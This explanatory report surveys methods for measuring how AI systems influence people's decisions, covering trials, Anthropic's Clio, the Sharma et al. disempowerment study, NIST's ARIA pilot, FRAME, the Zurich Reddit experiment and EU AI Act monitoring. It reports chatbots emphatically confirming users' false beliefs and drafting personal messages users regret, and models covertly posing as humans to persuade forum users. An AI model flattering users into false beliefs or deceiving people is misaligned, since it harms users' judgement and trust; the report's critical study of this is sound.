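Critics of large AI trials usually object that the results will describe a system nobody uses any more. In Dane County, assignment began in 2017, and the analysis published in 2025 still used interim data. The delay did little harm because the court's score was a simple points system, but a chatbot would have gone through many versions in that time. METR's first trial took only a few months, and because the tools had improved, METR began a second one two months after the first ended.

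Keeping the same version throughout a trial, as both the practitioners and the guidelines suggest, lets researchers know which system they tested, but the result will still describe an old version once the system is updated. It may be better to keep the trial running. Once a court or hospital has a routine for assigning cases at random, it can add each new version as another group and drop the old ones. Medical researchers call this a platform trial. It suits places where assignment takes as little effort as it did in Dane County, and where people will keep accepting that some cases get no advice or advice from an older version.

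For systems that give a simple recommendation, researchers can also work out how much a new version could affect decisions by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases. If the recommendations agree in 98 of every 100 cases and are shown to staff in the same way, the new version can change the overall approval rate by at most 2 percentage points, as long as the altered cases don't affect how staff treat the others. If 10 of every 100 recommendations changed, that would be a reason for a new trial. This method doesn't work for chatbots, because their wording differs every time.

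Even if people change more slowly than models, findings about how staff use advice may not last longer than findings about its accuracy. In METR's experience, developers' willingness to work without AI fell noticeably within about a year. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguishes how well people use a model now, which a trial can measure, from how well they will use it after several years of practice. A company deciding whether to release the model may need to know the latter, but no trial can measure it before the release.

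## What can be learned from records of real use?

Once a model is on the market, its provider holds records of how people use it. A chatbot's record usually contains both sides of each conversation, the date, the model version and any rating the user gave. A decision support system's log might show the score the system produced, whether the worker opened it and what she entered afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that large collections of these records also let researchers study rare events. If something happens in one conversation in 2,000, an experiment with 500 conversations will probably contain no case of it.

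### Studying conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so researchers need a way to study these records without reading them. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024. For each conversation, a language model answers set questions and writes a short description that leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, because a pattern shared by only two people could identify them. The researchers see counts and summaries instead of messages.

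This protects users but makes mistakes harder to catch. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study how conversations with Claude might distort users' beliefs and decisions. While developing their method, they noticed that the summaries did not always match the conversations.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60 per cent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for what they call disempowerment. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really her own, or act against her values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each of these outcomes.

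| Type of potential | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model supports a false or doubtful belief | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgment distortion | The user lets the model decide what is right or wrong | He trusts only the model's moral guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands personal decisions to the model | He does so in many areas of his life |

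They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the model as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, including most technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The severe forms of the other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Software development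 made up about 40 per cent of all use.

Most often, the model agreed emphatically with something the user already believed, and the user then built on that agreement. It rarely invented falsehoods. In cases of action distortion, it typically wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged.

Rates this low depend heavily on the accuracy of the classifier. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, for example, it would produce about 750 false cases, or two thirds of the 1,140. The initial filter made the opposite error, removing about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.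 The differences between topics are probably more reliable, because errors would have to be much more common in one topic than another to create them.

### Ratings and a rising trend

To study users' opinions and changes over time, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic keeps these rated conversations longer than ordinary ones.

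Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three types. They also rated conversations above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it. A thumbs up is therefore a poor measure of whether the advice was good, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often replies were disempowering.

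The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise took several months, which counts against the new models as the cause, because a change in model behaviour should have shown up almost at once. The people who give ratings may also have changed. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will rate a conversation to complain about errors, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. Changes in topic don't explain the whole rise, because the rates also went up within the riskiest topics.

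### What happened after the conversation

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the potential had turned into real effects. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them reported cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted on the model's advice and seemed to regret it. Some had sent a message written by the model and came back to say it didn't sound like them.

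The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, because most people who regret a message probably don't return to the same conversation to say so. The study examined each conversation separately, so it would miss regret that a user mentioned in a new conversation the next day.

That argument is reasonable for estimating how often people held such beliefs or took such actions after talking to Claude, but it does not make the figures a lower bound on Claude's influence. A man who arrives convinced that his neighbours are spying on him might have confronted them anyway. The study would count his case if he reported the confrontation, even if Claude's agreement made no difference. The count therefore leaves out some people Claude influenced and may include others it did not, and nobody knows which error is larger.

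### Filling in the two missing decisions

To measure a chatbot's influence, researchers must compare the decision a user made with the one she would have made without the chatbot. A chat log usually contains neither, because the first is made later, in a doctor's surgery or a manager's office, and the second never happens. Longer logs or a better classifier can't supply the missing decisions, but other information can provide partial evidence about each.

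| Addition to the records | What it supplies | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up survey | The decision she made | People who reply resemble those who don't, and report accurately |
| Linked outcomes, such as medical records | The decision she made | The linked record captures the decision, and people who allow the link resemble others |
| Group from which the provider withholds the system at random | What people decide without it, on average | People in that group don't get similar advice from another chatbot |
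| Model update that reaches some users before others | The difference between two versions | Without the update, both groups would have changed in the same way |

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether to resign from their jobs. A month later, 200 of them answer a survey, and 60 of those have resigned. That is 30 per cent of the people who replied, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the others resigned, to 86 per cent, if they all did. The researchers can apply the 30 per cent figure to the whole group only if they assume that people who didn't reply resigned at the same rate as those who replied.

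Linked records don't depend on memory or on who answers a survey. They are easiest to obtain at work, where the same software may record both the advice and the decision. In the Kenyan clinics, for example, researchers could compare an officer's notes before and after the advice. A consumer chatbot isn't linked to the records of its users' employers or doctors, and many users would be alarmed if it were.

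Even a perfect record of resignations doesn't show how many people would have resigned anyway. A provider could estimate this by withholding the chatbot from a random group of customers, but it couldn't tell which of them would have asked about resigning, so it would have to compare everyone in both groups. If the advice raises resignations by 3 percentage points among people who ask for it, and 1 per cent of customers ask, the resignation rates of the two groups would differ by only 0.03 points.

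It would be more efficient to randomise after someone asks the question, for instance by giving half of the users the usual advice and the other half a list of human career advisers. The effect would then be the full 3 points, provided that the second group didn't open another chatbot. Withholding the usual advice might be acceptable for career questions, but not for someone in danger.

Providers often release updates gradually anyway, which makes an easier comparison possible. Suppose a provider updates half of its users in March and the rest in April. During March, the share who say they will see a doctor about a symptom rises from 20 to 26 per cent in the updated half, and from 20 to 22 per cent in the other half. The estimated effect of the update is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The estimate is most convincing if the provider chose the first half at random. If it updated paying customers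 first, and more of them were office workers, a flu outbreak in offices could produce the same pattern. Sharma and colleagues had no such comparison, which is one reason they couldn't attribute the rise in mid-2025 to the new models.

Like any comparison of versions, this one could show no difference even if both versions steered people strongly in the same direction.

### What NIST has tried

Another approach is to recruit people who will use a system freely and report on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications had to plan meals, plan trips, or discuss television series without giving away the plot.

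NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent each application a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people chose their own programme, meal or journey and chatted for as long as they liked. NIST describes field testing as use under "pseudo-real world conditions". NIST set the tasks and provided the applications, so this too was a laboratory evaluation.

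Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10 (highest risk). NIST (2025) published three examples.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

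The meal planner looked riskiest in model testing and least risky in field testing. The television guide showed the opposite pattern, with its highest score in field testing. The choice of prompts may explain the meal planner's result. The fixed list of eight messages used in model testing included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", whereas field testers asked about meals they might want to cook.

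These scores are weak evidence. *Branching Out* (2025), which presents the same pilot results, cautions that they don't yet account for measurement uncertainty and that comparing applications by score is meaningless. Even the scores for a single application combine different questions, because only some of the tests included users' own impressions.

The question most relevant to influence in the field testers' questionnaire was how likely they were to watch the programme, cook the meal or take the trip, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The answers measure intentions, not actions, and the questionnaire did not ask what testers would have watched, cooked or visited without the application. NIST could fill both gaps fairly cheaply by giving a random half of the testers a cookbook instead of the chatbot, then telephoning everyone a week later to ask what they had for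 dinner. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations in the ARIA style, so other organisations may now try variations.

### What Schwartz and colleagues propose

Reva Schwartz, listed as head of the ARIA team in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview*, has since argued for a broader approach. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues distinguish a system's first-order effects, meaning its immediate output, from its second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. They argue that benchmarks can measure only first-order effects. Their plan starts by having the people a system will affect help decide which outcomes matter. Red teaming then finds ways the system can fail, and field testing shows how often those failures occur in regular use.

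The plan would improve construct validity because evaluators would have to say what they are trying to measure before choosing a test. It is less specific about comparison groups. The paper calls for estimates of what would happen without the evaluation, but measuring influence requires an estimate of what would happen without the AI system.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), an organisation based at Virginia State University and set up to do this kind of testing. FRAME plans to recruit panels of thousands of people to carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. For a particular industry, it could recruit specialists, such as qualified nurses. Its software would log whether participants used or ignored the AI, overrode its recommendations or went back to their old way of working.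 FRAME would also run the same tasks in scripted chatbot sessions, to show how far automated tests differ from tests with people.

Most organisations can't afford a permanent panel, so a shared one makes sense. Logging when people ignore the advice would also fill a gap, since most experiments show everyone the advice. But FRAME is still a proposal. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results and leave the exact formulas for later.

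The design also has two weaknesses as a measure of influence. FRAME would recreate workplaces with stand-in tasks instead of using an employer's data, which protects confidentiality but removes the real consequences. It would also rely partly on participants' accounts of how they used the AI, and Anthropic's experiment with analysts showed how poorly people recognise its influence on them. Researchers could use the logs to correct some of those accounts, but they would need a group doing the same tasks without AI to show what the advice changed. Schwartz and Waters mention quasi-experimental methods, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned, but don't say how FRAME would use them.

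### Who can see the records

For now, the most informative records belong to the companies whose products they might reflect badly on. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and rating scales, so another provider could run the same analysis on its own users. Outsiders can't check the original result because they don't have the conversations. Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing unflattering findings about its product, but nobody outside a company can tell which studies it decided not to publish. Readers also can't assume the study's results hold for other chatbots, which attract different users and answer them differently.

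Researchers can collect conversations themselves. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded and shared, and about a million of these conversations were released in 2024. Because the collection is public, anyone can repeat an analysis of it. But people who know that strangers may read their messages probably confide less. The collection is also anonymous, so nobody can contact them later to ask what they decided.

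### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich sought realism by experimenting on Reddit users without their consent. On the forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 comments there, written by language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For others, the researchers first used a model to guess the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. In one prompt, they falsely told the model that the users had consented.

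In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. They randomised which version of the AI answered a post, but compared the AI with whatever people happened to write, so some of the gap may come from differences in effort or in the posts answered. Deltas are also limited evidence of persuasion, because they are public statements that people can make without giving anything up.

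The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The best argument for the secrecy, and the researchers' reason for it, is that people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with an AI or taking part in a study. But the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and its members had come to talk to other people, sometimes about painful experiences. Because they didn't know about the study, they could not weigh its risks. The university's ethics committee had also advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

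The moderators pointed to a less intrusive method that OpenAI had used, in which models answered stored posts from the same forum and other people rated the replies. That harms nobody on the forum, but it doesn't show whether the person who wrote the post changed her mind. As a compromise, researchers could ask members to agree in advance that some commenters over the next few months may be AI, and explain everything afterwards. They would then have to assume that members who agree are about as persuadable as those who refuse, and that suspecting a commenter is AI doesn't change members' replies much.

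Companies routinely compare versions of a product on their own users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Outside researchers face more obstacles and would normally need approval from an ethics committee to do the same.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after release for "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring staff, assessing creditworthiness, advising judges and sorting emergency calls. General chatbots are not normally classed as high-risk, even when people ask them about their marriages, so the requirement does not cover most of the personal conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues.

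Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to monitor it, keep the logs under their control for at least six months and inform the provider if they find a risk. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

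None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

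The Act does not require anyone to measure a system's influence on the person who makes the decision. The closest it comes is Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Monitoring has to check continued compliance with that article too, so a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for evidence that people override the system when it is wrong. But the Act does not prescribe such a measure or call for a comparison with decisions made without the system. A bank could keep every log the law requires, find that its loan officers accepted 95 per cent of the recommendations, and still not know whether the system had changed half of their decisions or almost none.
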